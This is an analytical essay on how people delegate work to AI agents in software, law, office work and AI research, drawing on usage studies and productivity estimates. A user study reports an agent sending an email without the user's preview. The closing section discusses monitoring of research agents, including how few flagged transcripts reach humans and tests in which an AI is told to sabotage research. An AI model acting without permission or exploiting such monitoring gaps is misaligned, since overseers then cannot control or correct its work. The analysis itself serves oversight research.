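Bookkeepers have had a kind of automatic test for centuries. Each transaction appears in two accounts, so the totals have to match. But if an agent records a new computer as office rent, the books still balance. A hospital's software can warn that a dose is too high, but not that a doctor has prescribed a normal dose for the wrong disease. A program can find an undefined term in a contract, but it can't run the contract to see whether it protects the client, a question a court may settle years after both sides have signed.

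Data analysis is the knowledge work closest to programming, since analysts often already write code. But a script can run without errors and still average the wrong group of customers. Marketing work is hard to test well, but a dull advertisement does little harm, so a company can let an agent write many and see which ones work.

If these four features made coding agents easy to leave unsupervised, delegation should spread to data analysis first and to medicine and law last. But tasks within a field may differ more than the fields themselves do. A law firm could let an agent sort its incoming documents years before it let one negotiate a settlement.

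### A contract clause and a code change

The earlier checking rule shows how much later a lawyer should stop checking than a developer. Take a review that costs $300 of a lawyer's time and catches 60% of errors, where an uncaught error costs the client $20,000. These numbers are only illustrative. The review pays until the agent's error rate falls below

p = 300 / (0.6 × 20,000) = 2.5%

The threshold was about 6.7% for the code change in the earlier example. If both agents make an error in 4% of their work, the developer should let her agent work unchecked, but the lawyer should keep reading what hers produces. If error rates in both fields started equal and halved every year, the lawyer's agent would reach her threshold about 17 months after the developer's agent reached hers.

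The lawyer keeps checking because the loss from an uncaught error is 40 times as large in her work as in the developer's. Her review also costs 15 times as much, which alone would be a reason to do less of it.

The cost of checking matters more when deciding whether to use an agent at all. Suppose the developer could make the change herself for $100 of her time, with a 2% chance of an error, and the lawyer could write the clause for $400, with a 1% chance. Including the expected loss from their own errors, the work costs the developer $110 and the lawyer $600. If we ignore the agent's price, the cheapest choice depends on the agent's error rate.

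| | Do it oneself | Delegate and review | Delegate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Above 45% | 6.7% to 45% | Below 6.7% |
| Contract clause | Above 3.75% | 2.5% to 3.75% | Below 2.5% |

Developers can benefit from quite an unreliable agent because reviewing a change takes much less work than writing one. They therefore have a long time to learn where the agent fails before they have any reason to stop checking. Lawyers have hardly any such period because reviewing a clause saves them little work, so as their agents improve, they go almost directly from writing clauses themselves to accepting them unread. Delegation in law could therefore start late and then move quickly to unreviewed work, with lawyers having little of the experience that programmers gained.

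Other numbers would widen or narrow the lawyer's range, and her firm may require her to read every clause regardless of the rule. She would also struggle to measure her agent's 2.5% error rate, because only one clause in 40 contains an error, and that error may go unnoticed for years.

### Where people use agents now

Software still accounts for most recorded agent use, but its share depends heavily on what researchers count. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and classed nearly 50% as software engineering. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 published tools that connect agents to outside programs and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. He also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models.

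| What was counted | Software's share |
|---|---|
| Tool calls through Anthropic's API | Nearly 50% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | 58% |
| Published agent tools | 67% |
| Downloads of agent tools | 90% |

Counting tool calls favours coding, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a coding agent makes many calls to finish one job. It may read ten files, edit three and run the tests after each edit, whereas an agent answering a customer might look up the order and send one reply. If software jobs take five times as many calls as other jobs and account for half of all calls, they make up only a sixth of all jobs.

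Downloads favour coding even more. Stein took the download counts from two services that programmers use to install software, and he can't see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. An office worker who switches on the calendar connection built into ChatGPT doesn't appear in these counts. In the browser, however, productivity and learning tasks dominate, according to a study that Stein and Anthropic both cite. The study analysed usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company with a browsing agent.

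According to Anthropic's summary, no field other than software accounts for more than a few percentage points of tool calls. But Cosmic, a software vendor, quotes 9.1% for back-office automation from Anthropic's chart, followed by marketing (4.4%), sales (4.3%), finance (4.0%) and data analysis (3.5%). Ontargetish's *AI agents hit 50% in code, 4% in sales* quotes 0.9% for law from the same chart.

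Law's share is low, as the four features would predict, but the share for data analysis is lower than predicted. These shares are a poor test of the prediction because they aren't adjusted for how many people work in each field, and some data analysis is probably classified as software.

Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted without explicit instructions. Some office work scored high on autonomy. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 and agents that watched an inbox for urgent messages scored 7.5, both with a risk of 1.7. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are consistent with people leaving agents alone where mistakes do little harm. But Anthropic chose these groups as examples of high risk or high autonomy, so they don't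 show how the two are related in general. One group that traded cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

In Stein's data, tools that let an agent change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. An agent with such tools could do almost any office job, but the figures don't show which jobs people gave it. Most of the tools for making changes supported medium-stakes work, such as editing files, although tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

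### Coding agents in the hands of other professions

People outside software have also begun to use coding agents. Anthropic found in its June 2026 study of expertise that management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software. This does not necessarily explain the growth in writing and data analysis mentioned earlier, since programmers may be using the agent to write reports and lawyers may be using it to write software.

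Users in other professions did nearly as well as those in software. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Software occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 30% | 26% |
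| Verified success, sessions that produced code | 34% | 29% |
| At least partial success, sessions that produced code | 89% | 88% |

Knowing how to program therefore gives users only a modest advantage. This weakens one reason to think the pattern will stay within software, which is that only programmers can direct a coding agent. But the people in other professions who chose to use Claude Code are probably unusually comfortable with technology. Anthropic also had to infer each user's occupation from the transcript, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

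Both groups did better in sessions that produced code than in their sessions overall, so their success rate in sessions without code must have been lower. Part of that gap could come from how success was measured. Passing tests are evidence that a program works, but for a memo Anthropic has to rely more on whether the user said it was good. An excellent memo would not count as a verified success if the user left without commenting on it.

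A separate Anthropic report from June 2026, part of its Economic Index series on how people use Claude, compares the same kinds of output across products. Claude rated its own autonomy in each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). For 26 of 31 kinds of output, autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it (0.25 points) arose because people delegated more on the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they asked for different things.

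The largest contrast Anthropic describes is in how people produce blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. For similar requests, the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

This is good evidence that people can delegate writing much as they delegate code. It also suggests that the product and its users matter as much as the subject. Better models explain only part of the difference, since autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code among conversations served by Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model families. But people who write blog posts in a programming tool may already be used to handing over whole tasks, and we can't tell from a single prompt how much they rewrote afterwards. Anthropic also combined Cowork with ordinary chat, and figures for Cowork alone would better show whether office workers with their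 own agent behave as programmers do.

In chat and Cowork, people stayed closely involved in the most valuable work. Anthropic matched each work conversation to the occupation whose workers usually do that task. In the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

Delegation outside coding has not risen steadily either. An earlier report in the series distinguished automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai, the chat service, but Anthropic found that augmentation was ahead again by November 2025, after a broad shift across the service. Some people who wanted to hand over whole tasks may have moved to Claude Code.

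### An agent that sends the email

Students in one experiment cared less about how much was at stake than about whether the agent acted in front of other people. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots, but none had used a comparable agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each of five tasks on several scales from 1 to 5.

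| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right version of an assignment to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

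All 20 students said it was a problem that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, and 18 wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when a user regrets what the agent did without permission even though it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for someone to review it.

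The assignment task had the highest stakes, but the agent only named a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want control. They think people probably want control over an email because it can't be unsent and someone else will read it. They also point out that the two tasks differ in several other ways. Students thought the agent had done worst on the email, so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result.

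Pull requests already let programmers work the way these students wanted, with the agent doing all the preparation alone and a person seeing the result before it reaches anyone else. An office agent could do the same by leaving its emails in a drafts folder. If other workers want to approve only the last step, they might leave the agent alone for everything before it, much as programmers do now. That step is riskier for them, though, because a sent email is harder to undo than a merged change.

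The students were also using such an agent for the first time, and new users of Claude Code start out cautious too. After the experiment, 9 of the 20 said they would use OpenClaw only for low-risk personal tasks, and 7 said they would use it for many everyday ones. Their answers might be different after 750 sessions with it. Twenty computer science students are even weaker evidence of how lawyers or accountants would behave.

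### Which jobs people write agent instructions for

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) covers a wider range of occupations by looking at skill files, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job, such as preparing a monthly sales report. Someone who writes a skill file has usually decided to hand over a task repeatedly, so the file is a stronger sign of delegation than a single chat.

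Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 skill files from public GitHub projects and compared them with about 18,000 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They converted each text into a numerical vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar each task was to each file. An occupation's score is the average similarity between its tasks and all the files, weighted toward its more important tasks.

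Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191. Management analysts (0.185) and technical writers (0.172) scored nearly as high, while roofers (0.058) and oral surgeons (0.041) were near the bottom. Across occupations, the scores correlated more strongly with measures of what AI could do than with actual use of Claude. The rank correlation was 0.56 with a measure of how well AI could be trained to do the work, 0.47 with a measure of what current tools could speed up, and 0.26 with Claude use.

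The abilities of current tools don't fully explain the scores. In occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid jobs had higher scores, but in those that require a master's degree or more, better-paid jobs had lower ones. This pattern held after Lee and colleagues controlled for what current tools can do. They suggest that the better-paid work requiring advanced degrees may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals can choose how soon to write their methods down. If either explanation is right, better models alone won't lead the most highly trained professionals to delegate as programmers do.

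Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June Economic Index gives some support to the idea that experts do things they can't easily specify. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they tended to mention judgment, context and relationships with people.

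The skill files themselves are weaker evidence about the professions. They don't show whether anyone used them, or who wrote them, so a programmer could publish instructions for reviewing contracts that no lawyer ever opens. The scoring method adds another problem. Write v for the vector of a task, s₁ to sₙ for the vectors of the n skill files, and s̄ for their average. When all the vectors have length one, the average similarity is

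(v·s₁ + v·s₂ + … + v·sₙ) / n = v·s̄

The score therefore measures how close a task is to the average skill file. If 10,000 lawyers each published a perfect file for reviewing contracts, these would make up about 1% of the collection and hardly change the score for law. A low score may mean that few people delegate the work, or that the work is unlike what most skill files describe. Since the files come mainly from technically sophisticated early adopters, the average file is probably more like programming than law.

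Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in a second collection of skills from a different marketplace, so the patterns are less likely to be peculiar to GitHub. But using the same scoring method again wouldn't remove a problem with the method itself. It would help to count how many skill files closely match each task and to find out how often people in the relevant occupation run them.

### Turning other work into code

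Coding agents might also bring the advantages of software work, such as tests and version control, to other fields. A lawyer who has to find which of 500 contracts lack a certain clause could ask an agent to read them all, but she would then have 500 answers to check. If the agent instead writes a search program, she can test it on 20 contracts she has already read before running it on the other 480. The program applies the same rule to every contract, so she can correct a mistake once and run it again.

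Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to a Japanese news summary, more and more of these companies were using coding agents to bring software to non-technical jobs. Of 100 programs that companies had built with AI for their own use, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software. Non-technical staff mostly built programs for internal operations.

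The new tools may in turn help other agents. In Stein's data, the share of newly published tool packages created with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Coding agents are beginning to let non-programmers build their own tools, an advantage that only programmers used to have.

This works best when someone can state the task as a rule. A program can find a missing clause, but it can't easily determine whether an unusual clause is acceptable to this client. The lawyer may also be unable to read the program she relies on. Her 20 test contracts help, but they won't reveal a fault that affects only kinds of contracts she didn't include. In the earlier experiment with silent defects, Python beginners fixed only 17% of them.

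People may also build automatic checks for work that isn't done in code. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) chose tasks to represent the skills used in many computer-based occupations, and each task came with a program that checks the result. But test designers can decide the right answer in advance, while a firm needs to check work whose answer nobody knows yet.

A firm will also build a check only for work it repeats. If a check cost $20,000 to build and caught as many errors as the lawyer's $300 review, it would pay for itself after 67 clauses. A company that signs thousands of standard contracts could reach that number in a week, but a lawyer who writes one unusual clause a year would need 67 years. So the case for wider delegation is much stronger for routine, repeated tasks than for whole professions.

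### When a company delegates

Individual developers mostly decide how closely to watch their coding agents, but in other fields the employer may decide by building AI into its own systems. In an early Economic Index report, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. A company that sends every customer complaint through an agent has delegated the work even if its staff trust agents no more than before. Delegation could spread this way without the gradual change in users' habits that Anthropic saw in Claude Code.

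It is hard to say how far companies have gone in delegating other work to AI, because much of the evidence so far comes from sellers of AI. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed over 500 technical leaders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations use agents for work "well beyond chat interfaces and single-step automation". Technical leaders probably know most about their own departments, where much of the work is software. The interviews for *Working with AI* covered a wider range of employers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, but all of them were Anthropic's customers. The most valuable uses in those interviews often involved reorganising people's roles, which takes more than giving each employee an agent.

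*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers non-technical work at a company that uses agents heavily. It reports that Anthropic processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson as agents spread. The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Tracking the same people is better than comparing experienced users with new ones, although a fast-growing company would have had more contracts to process anyway. Anthropic's lawyers and accounts payable staff also got through more work, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

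Checking has become the limit in non-technical work too. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Business Today reports that the share of interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic's lawyers can't use a test suite to check whether contracts are as good as before, and counting the contracts processed doesn't measure their quality.

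Delegation can also deprive people of the experience they need to check the work, as Bainbridge warned. At one law firm in the *Working with AI* interviews, AI began writing the first drafts of some documents, and junior lawyers lost the practice they used to get from drafting. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. Each review takes more of the lawyers' time, but the juniors learn how to review a draft.

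## Delegation in AI research

Much of AI researchers' work is already code, so they can hand it directly to a coding agent. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in early 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are increasingly part of research at the leading AI companies, and that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming.

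Those observers rely on the second inference. Its first premise, that people already delegate the engineering, is well supported. The premise that they will also delegate the rest of the research (B2) is much less certain, and depends partly on what that work is.

### Six phases of research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Epoch doesn't say how much of each phase is coding, so the last column here is only a rough guide.

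| Phase | What it covers | How much is coding |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Almost none |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little |
| Build | Code and datasets | Most |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Some |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Some |
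| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Almost none |

Suppose a researcher suspects that training a model on more mathematics problems would also make it better at planning. She has to decide whether the question is worth a week of scarce computing time and design a fair comparison. Then she builds the dataset and the training code, keeps the run going when a machine fails, works out whether the result is real, and convinces her colleagues. The record of coding agents is direct evidence about delegating the building and the scripts for running and analysing the experiment, but it provides little evidence about whether she would let an agent choose the question.

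Even the engineering in AI research is harder to check than most software. If the agent accidentally copies some of the test problems into the training data, the program still runs, and the model scores higher only because it has already seen the answers. Ordinary software tests would seldom catch this mistake.

Automated research might also not require every phase of human research. Epoch points out that AI systems could share results without writing memos, and that they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A company could then automate its research even if agents never learned to do some of what its researchers do now.

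### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Until June, agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher's agents now used over $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

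We can't tell from the running time of OpenAI's agents whether they did more or less than three people's work, although 3.1 workdays may sound like three additional researchers, as Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. If the agents waited as much as Blahunka's did in the night he timed, those 3.1 workdays, or 25 hours, would contain only about six and a half hours of work by the model. But agents usually work several times faster than people.

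Useful work by agents may also do little for the research as a whole. If coding takes up a share s of a project and agents make the coding k times as fast, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time and agents do it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic considers its review bottleneck an example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

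OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort the tokens (the pieces of text, often about a word long, that language models read and write) produced by its researchers' agents. Every category grew between January and August, including code, which was the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

This gives B2 some support, because delegation has spread from building experiments to running them. But total use rose so steeply that a category could have grown several-fold while its share fell.

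The small share of tokens used for planning is harder to interpret, because decisions take few words. If an agent wrote 50,000 tokens of code for each experiment and 200 tokens recommending the next one, planning would make up about 0.4% of its output, even if the researchers followed every recommendation. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This is better evidence that planning has stayed with people than the token count is.

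OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a single hint or a complete change of plan, so this figure doesn't show how much of the success was due to the agent.

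The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Checking whether a crashed program now runs is easy, but finding out whether someone interpreted an experiment correctly may take months. These success rates therefore probably describe the part of research that most resembles ordinary programming.

By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For a research task to be well defined, someone must first decide what to find out and what would count as an answer. People at OpenAI may therefore have delegated several days of work while still doing most of the planning, much as Claude Code users do in ordinary programming.

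### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic announced on 17 September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale for how far AI automates a task.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
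|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Works as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the result |
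| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

On this scale, Claude leads when a person makes a general request, supervises the work and approves the result. The login repair described earlier would qualify if the developer wrote only "fix the failing tests" and then approved the change. The 26% therefore measures how much work people delegate with little direction. It doesn't measure whether Claude decides what to study, which is what leading a research project ordinarily means.

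Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and about two-thirds was at level 3, where people still make the decisions. Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work and the lack of a standard method. A rater that sees only records may also miss decisions people made in unrecorded conversations. Epoch, which invented the scale, describes its own ratings as quite subjective.

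A jump from 1% to 26% in six months could come from a fairly small improvement. If most of a class scores 48 on an exam with a pass mark of 50, three more points per student would turn a low pass rate into a high one. Similarly, many of Anthropic's research tasks may have been just short of level 4 in February.

The share could also have grown without Claude taking over any work from people. Suppose Anthropic had 100 research jobs in February and Claude led one of them. If people kept the other 99, but Claude took on 34 new jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, it would lead 35 out of 134, or 26%. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is of this kind. In April 2026, it made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's API, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

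### Choosing the next step

Anthropic says in its June report that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. But it also describes a test of a smaller kind of judgment, choosing the next step in an investigation. The test used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led to a detour.

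Each model received only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the rest of the session, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This does not mean that Claude now chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because the test includes only moments when the researchers chose badly. If two chess players are equally good and we look only at positions where the first one blundered, the second would have played better in most of them, since neither blunders often. A model that was only as good as the researchers might therefore win well over half the comparisons, although its advantage would be smaller if anybody would have found those moments difficult. The judge also knew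 that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

Anthropic agrees that the comparison isn't like for like, and uses the researchers' choices mainly to compare models with each other. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either percentage alone, since both models were given the same biased test. With only 129 moments, chance could easily shift each percentage by eight points, so the improvement may be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The rise is still some evidence for B2, because models seem to be improving at a kind of judgment that researchers use every day.

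Choosing a step within an investigation is still easier than choosing what to investigate. The researcher with the crashing training run already knows her goal and will know when she has reached it. If she were choosing between two research programmes, she might have to wait a year to learn which was better, and might never find out what the one she rejected would have produced.

### Research with a score

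Agents have done best in research where they can measure their own progress. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, so Claude only had to search for improvements and time them.

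In another experiment, agents also took over most of the design. Anthropic gave them an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

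This is the best evidence that delegation can extend from building experiments to designing them. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. A high score shows that the agents found something that works in the test setting, so people still had to find out whether it would help anywhere else.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. So an agent can complete the coding without producing research that experts accept.

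Two projects are too few to estimate how often this happens. If agents succeeded at such research half the time, they would still fail at both projects in a quarter of two-project studies. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the questions. Still, the study shows that progress in engineering doesn't settle B2, because the research failed in both projects even though the engineering was finished.

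These results suggest that delegation in AI research will spread first to work that a program can score, such as making code faster, rather than to work such as judging whether a surprising result matters. Delegation also spread first in software, where tests can catch some mistakes. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great ideas are rare. If so, agents could take over much of AI research even if people still chose the questions.

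### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done because of coding agents. He starts from the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code that Anthropic's typical engineer merges per day, and first uses a standard economic formula for combining coding with researchers' other work:

Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa sets b at one half and assumes pessimistically that AI doesn't speed up the other work at all. If the amount of code rises by a factor of 8, research output then rises by a factor of

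8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This result depends heavily on b. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the formula would give 2, and if they had spent 70%, about 4.3. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about b and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The result is much less sensitive to how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other and high when one can largely replace the other.

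| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

All three rows use the same eightfold increase in code. In the first, researchers code far faster but move most of their time to other work, where it is now more valuable. In the last, their coding speeds up less, but they spend nearly all their time on it. The differences in speed and time almost cancel out, so the estimate stays close to 2.83.

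Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. It could fall further if AI just writes longer programs. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Using a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, lowers the range to 1.84–2.08. Researchers may also write code that adds little, or code more than they should because it has become fun. But if AI made their other work 30% faster, the original estimate would rise to about 3.2.

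He thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no one else did.

Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that progress may be roughly proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold increase in output would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.77 (2.83^0.55). This may be why Anthropic reported in April that the acceleration due to AI was well short of a doubling, since it was estimating overall progress rather than individual researchers' output.

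### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November, METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's overall pace. Its staff had studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

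METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, close to the 1.77 from Greenblatt's formula. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both calculations involve guesses and cover different months. METR also warns that its benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they measure tasks that are easy to check.

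Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent claimed to get about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, in informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of its small sample and its framing. In one METR experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

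According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

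METR's findings also show why faster research is poor evidence of full delegation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI advances the work mainly by helping people, and seldom makes contributions entirely on its own. In a statement published with ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. So far, Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace while people kept making the most important decisions.

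### The oversight gap

If researchers delegate more, they also have more to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it.

The gap between the checking needed and the checking done can grow even while people do more checking. Suppose a team runs 10 experiments a week, each of which needs two hours of checking, and spends 18 hours checking them. The gap is two hours. Agents then let the team run 30 experiments a week, which need 60 hours of checking, and free enough time for people to do 40. The team now spends more than twice as long checking, but the gap has grown to 20 hours.

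Chan and colleagues also describe how automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which people can audit more easily than a human colleague's thinking, and agents may eventually make fewer errors than people. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. But researchers may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to check the agents' work, as Bainbridge warned, and faster research could make each decision about the next model more consequential.

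The paper proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. AI companies have published figures that resemble some of them.

| Proposed metric | Nearest published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Benchmark results, which many companies publish | How much real research AI does |
| Staff views on AI and productivity | Anthropic: about 4 times the output, in a March poll | Whether the staff are right |
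| Defects in AI-made work, by level of oversight | Anthropic: automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents | Defects that caused no incident, and the effect of more or less human review |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Anthropic: a monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 in August | How many were attempts at subversion, and what the monitor missed |
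| Distribution of computing power | Anthropic: about 6% of AI research computing went to safety in one July week | Any trend over time |

The one-in-47,000 figure is as hard to interpret as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, because agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous or the monitor may rarely notice when they do. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it. This would show how well the monitor detects sabotage, but not how often agents attempt it unprompted.

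People see very little of what Anthropic's agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. This may be adequate oversight if the automated systems pick the right 50, but the human reviewers would hardly ever find out if they didn't, because they see only what the systems send them.

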